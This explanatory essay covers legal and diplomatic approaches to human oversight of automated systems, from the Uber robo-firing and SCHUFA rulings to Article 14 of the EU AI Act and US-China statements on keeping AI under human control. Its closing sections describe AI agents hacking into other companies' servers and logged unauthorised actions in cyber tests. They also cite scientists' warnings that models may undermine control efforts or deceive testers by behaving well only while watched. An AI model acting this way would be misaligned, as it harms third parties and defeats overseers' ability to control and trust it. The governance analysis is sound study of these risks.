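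Uber did better at first, and the drivers appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on 4 April 2023. In one case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber had told drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud. The drivers could no longer work through the app, lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact about the deactivation. Uber replied that the decisions were not solely automated, because its employees had reviewed them.

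The court did not accept this. The London barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes it as finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the appeal judges overturned the earlier ruling on this point. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes Uber's argument as an attempt to rely on a "human in the loop", a term familiar from the weapons debate. The argument failed because the judges looked at what the reviewers had done.

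The court decided this on the facts, so another company could win with better evidence. It would have to show that its reviews were real, for instance with records of employees overruling the software or speaking to a driver before deciding. Following the authorities' advice to record the degree of human involvement would help an honest company produce that evidence.

In the dispute the press called the "robo-firing" case, the drivers had mainly asked Uber for information, not for a ruling on whether it could dismiss them by algorithm. They won a right to have the decisions explained, and the court held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold the information they needed to understand those decisions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October a court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000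 for each further day. This is a small sum for a large company, but few of the texts on human control come with any penalty.

The other two judgments concerned less drastic decisions. According to WageIndicator, drivers in one case asked Ola about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, among other things, and drivers in the other asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings. Companies make such decisions constantly and cannot practically have a person review each one.

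In a newer collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 because its system sets drivers' pay for each ride and assigns rides without human intervention. If the allegations are correct, there is not even a nominal human reviewer whose role the court could assess. The dispute would then depend on how much these decisions affect drivers and whether Uber can rely on one of the exceptions.

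### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

The reviewers in the Uber case worked for the company that made the decision. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another decides, and each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden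 asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU set out three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. **It must be solely automated.** A computer produced the score by profiling, so this was not in dispute.
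3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that if the score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".

Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision, at least when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA may calculate such scores only under one of the exceptions and with the accompanying safeguards. The judges' main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

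The judges looked at how closely the bank's results followed the score, and Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the outcome rests on the German court's factual finding on this point. The judges did not ask whether anyone at the bank had reviewed the application, so their test differs from the authorities' 2017 test and can lead to a different conclusion.

Suppose that three banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores.

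| What the bank does | Is the bank's review meaningful under the 2017–18 guidance? | Is the agency's score itself a decision under the SCHUFA judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk confirms refusals in ten seconds each; 1,000 refusals | No | Yes |
| Loan officers read every file and may approve any of them; 980 refusals | Yes | Probably, since a low score almost always leads to refusal |
| Loan officers read every file and may approve any of them; 600 refusals | Yes | Probably not, though the court gave no threshold |

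The second bank is the difficult case. Its officers may agree with the score because it is accurate or because they have stopped thinking for themselves, and the figure of 980 is consistent with both. The bank could find out by giving the officers a few test files with deliberately wrong scores and seeing whether they notice. The result would matter under the guidance but not under the court's reasoning, because the score has almost the same effect on applicants either way.

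To avoid the SCHUFA judgment, a company has to rely less on the score. Employing better reviewers is not enough. This closes much of the loophole created by the word "solely", but perhaps only where one company calculates the score and another uses it. The judges referred to a situation with "three stakeholders", meaning the agency, the lender and the applicant. A bank that calculates its own scores can also explain them, so the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker there, and the quality of the bank's human review matters more.

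### The British wording

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Section 4A, on automated decisions, to the British text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Article 22A, in that section, uses the expression "meaningful human involvement", which puts into law what had been advice in 2017.

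"Meaningful human involvement" differs from the weapons campaign's "meaningful human control" by one noun, but it very probably has a different origin. The Article 29 Working Party chose "involvement" for the sentence in its final guidelines that requires oversight to be meaningful. The British regulator belonged to that body at the time, and the reading list includes the regulator's own paper on big data. Anyone drafting an amendment to Article 22 would have started from this guidance. This account of the origin is inferred from the wording and the setting, and is not documented.

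Parliament left the expression largely undefined. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone considering whether human involvement is meaningful must take into account, "among other things", how far the decision "is reached by means of profiling". This is close to the SCHUFA approach because it makes the machine's share of the work relevant. If a bank refuses a loan almost entirely because of a score, that counts against its claim that a person was meaningfully involved.

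Profiling is a poor indicator in other cases. The guidelines of 2017 and 2018 give the example of speeding fines that depend only on camera evidence. The process is automated but need not involve profiling, since nobody evaluates the driver's habits or character. An official who signs 500 such fines a day without looking at the photographs reviews them only in name, like the bank's clerk, but checking for profiling, the one factor Parliament named, would not reveal this. Courts would have to consider other factors under "among other things", most obviously the reviewer's authority, competence and information.

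## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies when a company designs software, earlier than data protection law, which applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. "High-risk" covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued.

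The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### From the 2020 white paper to the Act

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a future law, including a possible requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI. The Commission drew on the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines. More than 350 organisations had tested the checklist in those guidelines, and one finding was that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight.

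The Commission gave four examples of what oversight could mean:

- A person must approve the output before it takes effect, for instance when an authority refuses someone social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as when software turns down a credit card application.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can switch it off, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
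- The designers build in limits, so that a driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

The white paper's last example counts a limit fixed at the design stage as human oversight. The disarmament group Article 36 had refused to count such limits as control over a weapon. The final Act is stricter on this point because it requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use. Built-in limits can contribute to that, but they do not seem to be enough by themselves.

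The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act already covered human oversight in Article 14. France and the Czech Republic each suggested two sets of changes while chairing the Council, where EU governments negotiate, and Parliament voted on its own amendments in June 2023. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes proportionality as the decisive criterion in these negotiations. The final Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024.

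### Did the drafters cite the weapons debate?

The white paper mentions neither meaningful human control nor the weapons talks. The Commission states on the first page that the paper does not deal with military AI. Its list of international organisations doing important work on AI includes the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD, but not the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal cites political sources including the white paper, conclusions by EU governments and several resolutions of the European Parliament. It gives most weight to Parliament's resolution of October 2020 on the ethics of AI, which formally asked for legislation. It also mentions Parliament's work on AI in criminal justice and in education. It leaves out the resolution of January 2021, then only three months old, in which Parliament demanded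 meaningful human control over both military and civilian AI. That resolution would have been the obvious one to cite for the phrase.

Griesel and Matschak trace the oversight clause through civilian documents only. They start with the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, in which the Commission did not yet use the term "human oversight" but wanted people to be able to retrace how a system had reached a decision. They then connect the 2019 guidelines with Article 22 of the GDPR. During the negotiations, Belgium (2021) likewise told the other governments that Article 22 was important for the AI Act.

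The lack of citations to arms control proves little, since the drafters had excluded military AI from the start and had no reason to refer to it. The civilian sources they did cite are better evidence and are enough to explain where the clause came from. An indirect link through the European Group on Ethics is still possible, although the 2019 guidelines had already used the word "oversight" for civilian AI.

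### What the system must allow people to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives the current wording of the clause. To illustrate its five paragraphs, suppose the hiring tool ranks 2,000 applicants for jobs at the supermarket chain and recommends 100 for interview. The white paper had proposed always treating recruitment software as high-risk because of its importance to individuals and to EU law on equality at work.

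Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk AI system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. The campaign group Article 36 had rejected "effective" as a description of human control over weapons because the word concerns outcomes.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, a supermarket manager might use a tool meant for sorting job applications to decide which current employees to dismiss.

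Under paragraph 2, human oversight is a safety measure. The paragraph does not raise an objection like Christof Heyns's, that letting machines decide whom to kill may be inherently wrong. If someone showed that a human overseer made a hiring tool less fair, paragraph 2 would give no reason to keep the overseer, although the rest of Article 14 would still require that someone be able to oversee the tool.

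Paragraph 3 makes the oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer, or do both. Griesel and Matschak argue that proportionality leaves limited room for weak measures, because every system covered by the article is high-risk. That seems right for a system that works unsupervised, but it does not determine whether a recruiter should check every application or one in ten.

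**Paragraph 4** requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the provider tested it mainly on office jobs, and notices when it suddenly rejects everyone over 50 |
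| Remain aware of automation bias | The training and the screen remind her that a high score may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 means a close match with past employees, not an 80 per cent chance of doing well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can move a rejected applicant to the interview list |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the ranking before any rejection letters go out |

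The first and fourth rows address the split between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described, because the provider must enable someone on the deployer's side to understand the system's limits too.

The row on automation bias is weaker because a person can know about the tendency and still have it. Paragraph 4 does not require anyone to check whether overseers notice errors. The other rows also describe what a person is able to do. A provider could supply an excellent override button that the deployer's recruiter never uses.

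### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their features, typically their faces, with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system to look for banned fans. It scans 50,000 visitors at an event and wrongly matches one in every 1,000, producing 50 false matches. If a guard wrongly confirms one false match in ten, an average of five innocent visitors are turned away or questioned. If a second, equally careful guard must also confirm each match, and the guards' mistakes are independent, the average falls to one innocent visitor every two events.

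The word "separately" matters because a guard who sees a colleague's answer first may simply agree with it. But two people working separately may still make the same mistake from the same blurred picture, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

This part of Article 14 comes closest to Article 36's demand for human control over individual attacks, because people must judge each case before anyone acts. In the other paragraphs, they only need to be able to intervene.

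The two-person check has a large exception: it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so they may be where a second check is needed most. In a 2021 review of its plans for AI, which Griesel and Matschak cite, the Commission wrote that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. The duties in the first four paragraphs still apply, and other laws may still require one person to confirm a match.

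### Staffing, documentation and audit

The provider's design won't help much if the supermarket chain gives the job to an untrained temp. Article 26 therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This goes further than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the EU weakened in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires companies only to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26.

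Article 26 does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it. If the chain's recruiter has 40 hours for the 2,000 applications, she can give each one 72 seconds. If she reads them all properly, the tool saves hardly any work. Griesel and Matschak raise the general difficulty that it is unclear how to combine such demanding oversight with software meant to save money by deciding autonomously.

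She could instead spend 20 hours of her week on the 100 recommended applicants, at twelve minutes each, and the other 20 on 200 randomly chosen rejections, at six minutes each. If the tool has wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the 1,900, or 95 people, she would expect to find about ten of them in her sample. That should be enough for her to notice that something is wrong. But the other 85 will remain rejected unless she stops the tool and has someone go through the applications again.

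This arrangement might well satisfy Article 14, because the recruiter can monitor the tool and intervene, but a human would not decide every application. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and under the GDPR the 1,700 rejections that nobody has read would probably count as solely automated decisions. Even if the chain complied with Article 14, it would then need to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and offer human intervention to applicants who ask for it.

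Before selling the tool, the provider must write technical documentation showing how the tool meets the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of this documentation. The provider then has to assess whether the tool complies. The Omnibus indicates that, among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may currently need an outside body to do this assessment, so the provider of a hiring tool does it itself.

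Public authorities can examine the documentation later, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through those authorities. If the same company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the EU's AI Office is responsible for supervision. The office can inspect premises, question staff and order the company to explain its system.

An assessment before the sale can show that the tool has an override function and that the instructions describe its limits, but not whether the supermarket's recruiter has 72 seconds or twelve minutes. An inspector would need to look at how the deployer staffs the work, and probably at how often the recruiter disagrees with the tool, to find out whether the oversight is real.

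### A condition for using machines, not a ban

Under Article 14, a high-risk system that people cannot oversee breaches the Act, much as a machine without its required guard breaches product safety law. The authorities can order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market, and they can impose fines. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, an anonymous compliance guide, fines for breaching Article 14 can reach €15 million or a percentage of the company's turnover. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus also allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover if a company ignores the office's orders.

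The sanction resembles the weapons ban that the campaign group Article 36 wanted, but the AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to oversee the system, not judge each case. The hiring tool may reject 1,900 people by itself as long as the recruiter can understand it, correct it and stop it. A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities, but Article 14 gives her no right to have a person decide her case.

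The Act's outright prohibitions are in Article 5. The Omnibus added two that apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Nobody may use any system to make such material.

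A use banned by Article 5 remains illegal even if a trained employee approves each image and so has complete control over the output. San Francisco's ban on lethal police robots works the same way. Legislators who want to ban a use of a machine entirely need a rule like Article 5, because Article 14 only regulates how the machine is used.

### Weapons fall outside the Act

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An autonomous weapon therefore does not have to meet Article 14, even if nobody can understand or stop it. The word "exclusively" means that if a company sells image recognition software to both an army and a supermarket chain, the military purpose does not exempt the civilian sale.

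The exclusion of military AI fits the Act's legal basis. The Commission proposed the Act mainly under the EU's power to regulate the internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member states, while defence policy lies largely with national governments. Still, the result is odd given that the debate over human control began with weapons. The EU has a detailed, binding list of what an overseer of hiring software must be able to do, while the CCW parties still disagree on whether a commander must be able to recall a weapon.

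### The postponement and the missing standard

Articles 14 and 26 are law, but companies do not have to comply with them yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed that date.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Oversight duties for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and biometric identification |
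| 2 August 2028 | Oversight duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after that date. If the provider lawfully sells the first copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it may keep selling the same version to private employers for years without complying with Article 14. Frequent software updates should limit the effect of the exemption, but much will depend on what the authorities regard as a significant change. The exemption also gives providers an incentive to release products just before the deadline.

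The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. Many countries had been late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act, and the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies write these standards to turn general legal requirements into specifications. The standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the EU has officially recognised, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

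Article 14 needs such a standard more than some other parts of the Act because much of it depends on what is "appropriate and proportionate". Griesel and Matschak were discussing international draft standards on oversight in 2024, yet two years later the lack of finished standards was still delaying the law. Under the same article, a demanding standard could require the provider to put deliberate errors in front of typical users and measure how many they catch, while a weak one might be met with a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could answer some of the same questions.

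For certain products, other laws may matter more than the text of Article 14. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for other regulated products where existing product law protects people at least as well.

### South Korea and the Council of Europe

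South Korea's framework law on AI, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a similar duty. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must have people manage and supervise it, and must also manage risks and keep records. The statute specifies little about what the supervisor must be able to do and leaves the details to later rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges states to have adequate oversight requirements that suit the context and the risks, but lets each state decide what they are. A country could comply with a law as detailed as Article 14 or a much shorter one. The convention does not cover national defence, and the Korean law exempts AI used only for defence or national security, so neither regulates autonomous weapons.

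## Keeping AI itself under human control: the international statements

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a person must be able to stop a particular product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made a much broader request in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calling on research and development organisations to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The request concerns AI systems in general, whatever people use them for, rather than a particular attack or a decision on a job application.

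Scientists, company employees and other governments have since published statements on the same subject. Many of these statements express concern about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. But "control" does not mean the same thing in all of them, and some of the best-known never use the phrase "human control".

### Three meanings of "human control"

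Suppose a software company leaves an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks by itself, to finish a program overnight. The agent needs a file it has no permission to read, so at midnight it breaks into another company's server and copies the file. An engineer notices at eight in the morning and shuts the agent down. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed actual incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems.

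Whether the agent was under human control depends on what the phrase means:

- People decide each use. Nobody approved the break-in, so people had no control over the act that mattered.
- People can correct or stop the system. The engineer did stop it, so the company had control in this sense, though it used it eight hours late.
- Humanity keeps authority over the technology's course. One break-in hardly affects this. People would lose such authority if, for example, every government wanted to slow AI development and none could, because each expected its rivals to carry on.

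The disarmament group Article 36 wanted a person to decide on each attack. It would be hard to require a person to approve each step a general-purpose agent takes. If the agent takes 10,000 steps a day and each approval takes ten seconds, a day's approvals would take almost 28 hours. This is probably why most statements on advanced AI call for the ability to stop systems, or for authority over the technology's direction.

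A company may be able to switch off all of its models even while competition keeps anyone from slowing the industry down. Being able to stop a system is also different from watching it. The agent in the example could have been interrupted at any time that night, but nobody was overseeing it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of safety principles that an international group of researchers helped write, lists "Interruptibility" and "Human Oversight" separately.

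### China's initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

China's initiative calls in a single sentence for human control and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. That wording suggests that people should be able to correct or stop a system, although it does not require a way to stop one. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists "controllability" between reliability and fairness among the qualities that AI should have.

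Two weeks after the initiative, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. The summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which uses the word "control" twice, both times in the phrase "issues of control", and never uses the phrase "human control". The first passage, which is about the most capable general-purpose models, links these issues to "alignment with human intent". Alignment is AI safety researchers' term for making a system pursue what people intend.

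The declaration lists "appropriate human oversight" among the many matters that governments need to address for AI in housing, employment or schools. The delegates used "oversight" for the AI that people already meet in daily life and "control" for powerful models that might not do what their designers intended. China accepted this wording even though it had just proposed its own.

### The scientists' dialogues

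Scientists from China and the West went into more detail at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and the fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026.

The first took place near Oxford, the day before the Bletchley summit. Its statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, calls for "sufficient human control" over advanced AI. Like "meaningful", "sufficient" does not specify how much control is enough.

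In Beijing in March 2024 the participants were much more specific. They listed red lines that no AI system should cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that one is that a system should not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Here the scientists did ask people to decide each use, but only for a few especially dangerous acts. The demand resembles Article 36's requirement that a person start each attack by a positive act. Another red line is that no system should "unduly increase its power and influence". This is harder to apply because somebody has to judge what is undue.

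Six months later, in Venice, the signatories warned in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that "loss of human control" over AI systems or malicious use of them could be catastrophic for humanity. They also admitted that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control such systems. They recommended, among other things, more research into how to check developers' and governments' safety claims.

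In a July 2025 statement from Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The statement's Chinese heading calls for the alignment and human control of advanced AI.

The Shanghai signatories feared that a system might deceive the people supervising it. The worry in the weapons talks was different: a commander loses control of a loitering munition because she cannot see what is happening around it or cannot reach it in time. More time and better information would help the commander, but they may not help a supervisor whose information comes from the deceptive system.

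### Three documents from the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories say companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

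Neither of these sentences contains the phrase "human control", yet the letter is the clearest request for authority over how the technology develops. It asks for the means to slow development if people later decide to, but does not ask anyone to slow down now.

In a speech in Shanghai that July, China's president, Xi Jinping, kept to the wording of 2023. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure "that AI is always under human control". MIRI, an AI safety organisation, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection meant to show China's willingness to cooperate. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*).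 The 2023 initiative had asked developers to keep their systems under control. Taken literally, control over AI's development is closer to what the company employees wanted, though Xi may not have intended a distinction.

President Donald Trump did not repeat the phrase. He wrote that day that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

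The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with a meeting by November. The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" in almost the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI". Both quoted passages mention a communication channel for incidents but not human control.

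An AI-generated summary in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* could mislead readers by stating that both leaders agreed AI development should remain under human control. Xi had said publicly that it should, but the passages that the two governments published on their dialogue do not include this point.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, published by the Western Journal, a partisan conservative outlet, quotes the commitments at length. Each company should have "robust internal controls" over its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

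"Controls" has yet another meaning here, which is company procedures, such as the rule that two people must sign a large cheque. The whole arrangement resembles how large companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and an audit committee. Such procedures could help people keep AI under control, but a company can have all of them and still not know how to stop one of its models.

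### Nuclear weapons and the Pope's address

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding is part of both arms control and AI diplomacy. It is also the clearest case in which governments want people to decide each use of a weapon, since almost everyone can see why a machine should not start a nuclear war.

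Later descriptions differ on what people must control. MIRI writes that Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agreement on human control over nuclear "command, control and communications", which covers far more than the decision to launch.

The difference would matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports with 97 per cent confidence that missiles are on the way, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a response with no other information and no time to question the report, a human has made the decision, but the machine has largely determined it, and the human involvement is close to token. Romansky's broader description would also require people to keep control of the warning system and the links that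 carry its messages.

The United States accepted the word "control" here, although it avoids the word in the Geneva talks. This may be because its concern in Geneva about continuous supervision hardly applies to a single decision to launch.

In a June 2024 speech to the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also said that people needed to keep proper control over the choices of AI programs in general, because human dignity depends on it. Heyns and the European Group on Ethics had also appealed to dignity. The speech is good evidence that one moral objection can cover both weapons and other AI, but it does not show that governments or AI scientists took their wording from the weapons campaign.

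### What would count as a breach?

The phrase "always remains under human control" in China's initiative has the same weakness as Lord Astor's 2013 promise about British weapons, because it doesn't say what counts as control. On a strict reading, the overnight break-in would be a breach, because for eight hours the agent did something that nobody wanted. But a developer could answer that the engineer was able to shut it down at any time.

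| Text | Does it use "human control"? | What would be a breach? | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's initiative, 2023 | Yes | A developer's system escapes control, which the text leaves undefined | It names nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | A government gives up cooperating on AI safety | Other governments, roughly |
| IDAIS red lines, Beijing, 2024 | No, but one requires "human approval" | A system copies or improves itself without approval | Testers with access to the system |
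| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | Yes | A government lets software decide on a launch | Hardly anyone outside that government |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Not in its main requests | None, because it asks others to act | Does not arise |
| US and Chinese accounts of their dialogue, 2026 | No | The two sides do not meet or do not set up the channel | Both governments, and probably the press |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | A company has no outside auditor, or its model hacks into a system | The company's auditors |

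Of these statements, the White House accord most clearly rules out the overnight break-in, although it does not mention human control. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could find a breach in the agent's logs without any theory of control. By contrast, the phrase "human control" appears in two of the statements that are hardest to check.

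Even the accord is weak on verification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. If each company chooses its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Hindustan Times notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The Beijing red lines have the opposite problem. A tester can put a model on an isolated computer, give it the means to copy its own files, and see whether it does, but the scientists who signed the statement cannot compel any company to allow the test. In Shanghai they asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Such a body would fill this gap if governments created it.

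Testing for control in general is much harder than testing for one forbidden act. The *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, calls it "exceptionally challenging" to establish safety guarantees for systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. A tester who tries 1,000 situations may still miss the one in which control fails. A model that can deceive its testers might also behave well only while it is being tested.

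### Did vague wording make agreement possible?

States may have been able to agree only because they had said so little. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which does not oblige either of them to stop any model. The September dialogue is stronger evidence for this view, because the two governments agreed to talk about the technology without agreeing on a name for it. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording", which falls short of adopting it.

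But China did not need any other government's consent to issue its initiative, so a search for compromise cannot explain why the initiative is vague. And the nuclear understanding shows that two rivals can agree on something fairly narrow, probably because neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war and so gave up little by making the promise. A government that promised to stop training powerful models on request would give up a great deal. On this evidence, how much a government must give up matters more than how broad the undertaking is, although vague wording is one way to give up less.

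Governments may also care less about human control than the statements suggest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the consultations held before a 2026 UN dialogue on AI governance. The consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) first, while most other groups put safety first.

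### A shared aim before a test

It is reasonable to defend vague statements on the grounds that people must agree on an aim before they can design a test for it. "Meaningful human control" also had no definition in 2013, but arguing about it helped diplomats produce a draft with fairly concrete measures. The discussion might never have started if a finished test had been required first.

The defence is stronger in one respect for advanced AI, because the science is missing as well as the political agreement. Governments could have put a time limit on a loitering munition in 2013 if they had wanted to. But as the Venice signatories acknowledged, nobody can yet specify a measurement that would show a powerful general-purpose model is under control. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for developing the tools first and leaves the decision to use them for later.

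The history of the weapons talks also counts against the defence. After more than a decade, the delegates had dropped "meaningful", and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument. If AI companies are close to automating their own research, governments may not have that much time. A vague aim can also become a substitute for a test. China's leaders used nearly the same words in September 2026 as in October 2023, and they didn't say either time how anyone would know that a system was under control.

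Another approach starts with verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua University researcher Dong (2026) points to 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in controlled cyber tests of agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. An institute can count such actions without first agreeing with anyone on what human control means. If American and Chinese institutes ran the same tests and compared results, they would have a common measurement to discuss, even if their governments did not trust each other.

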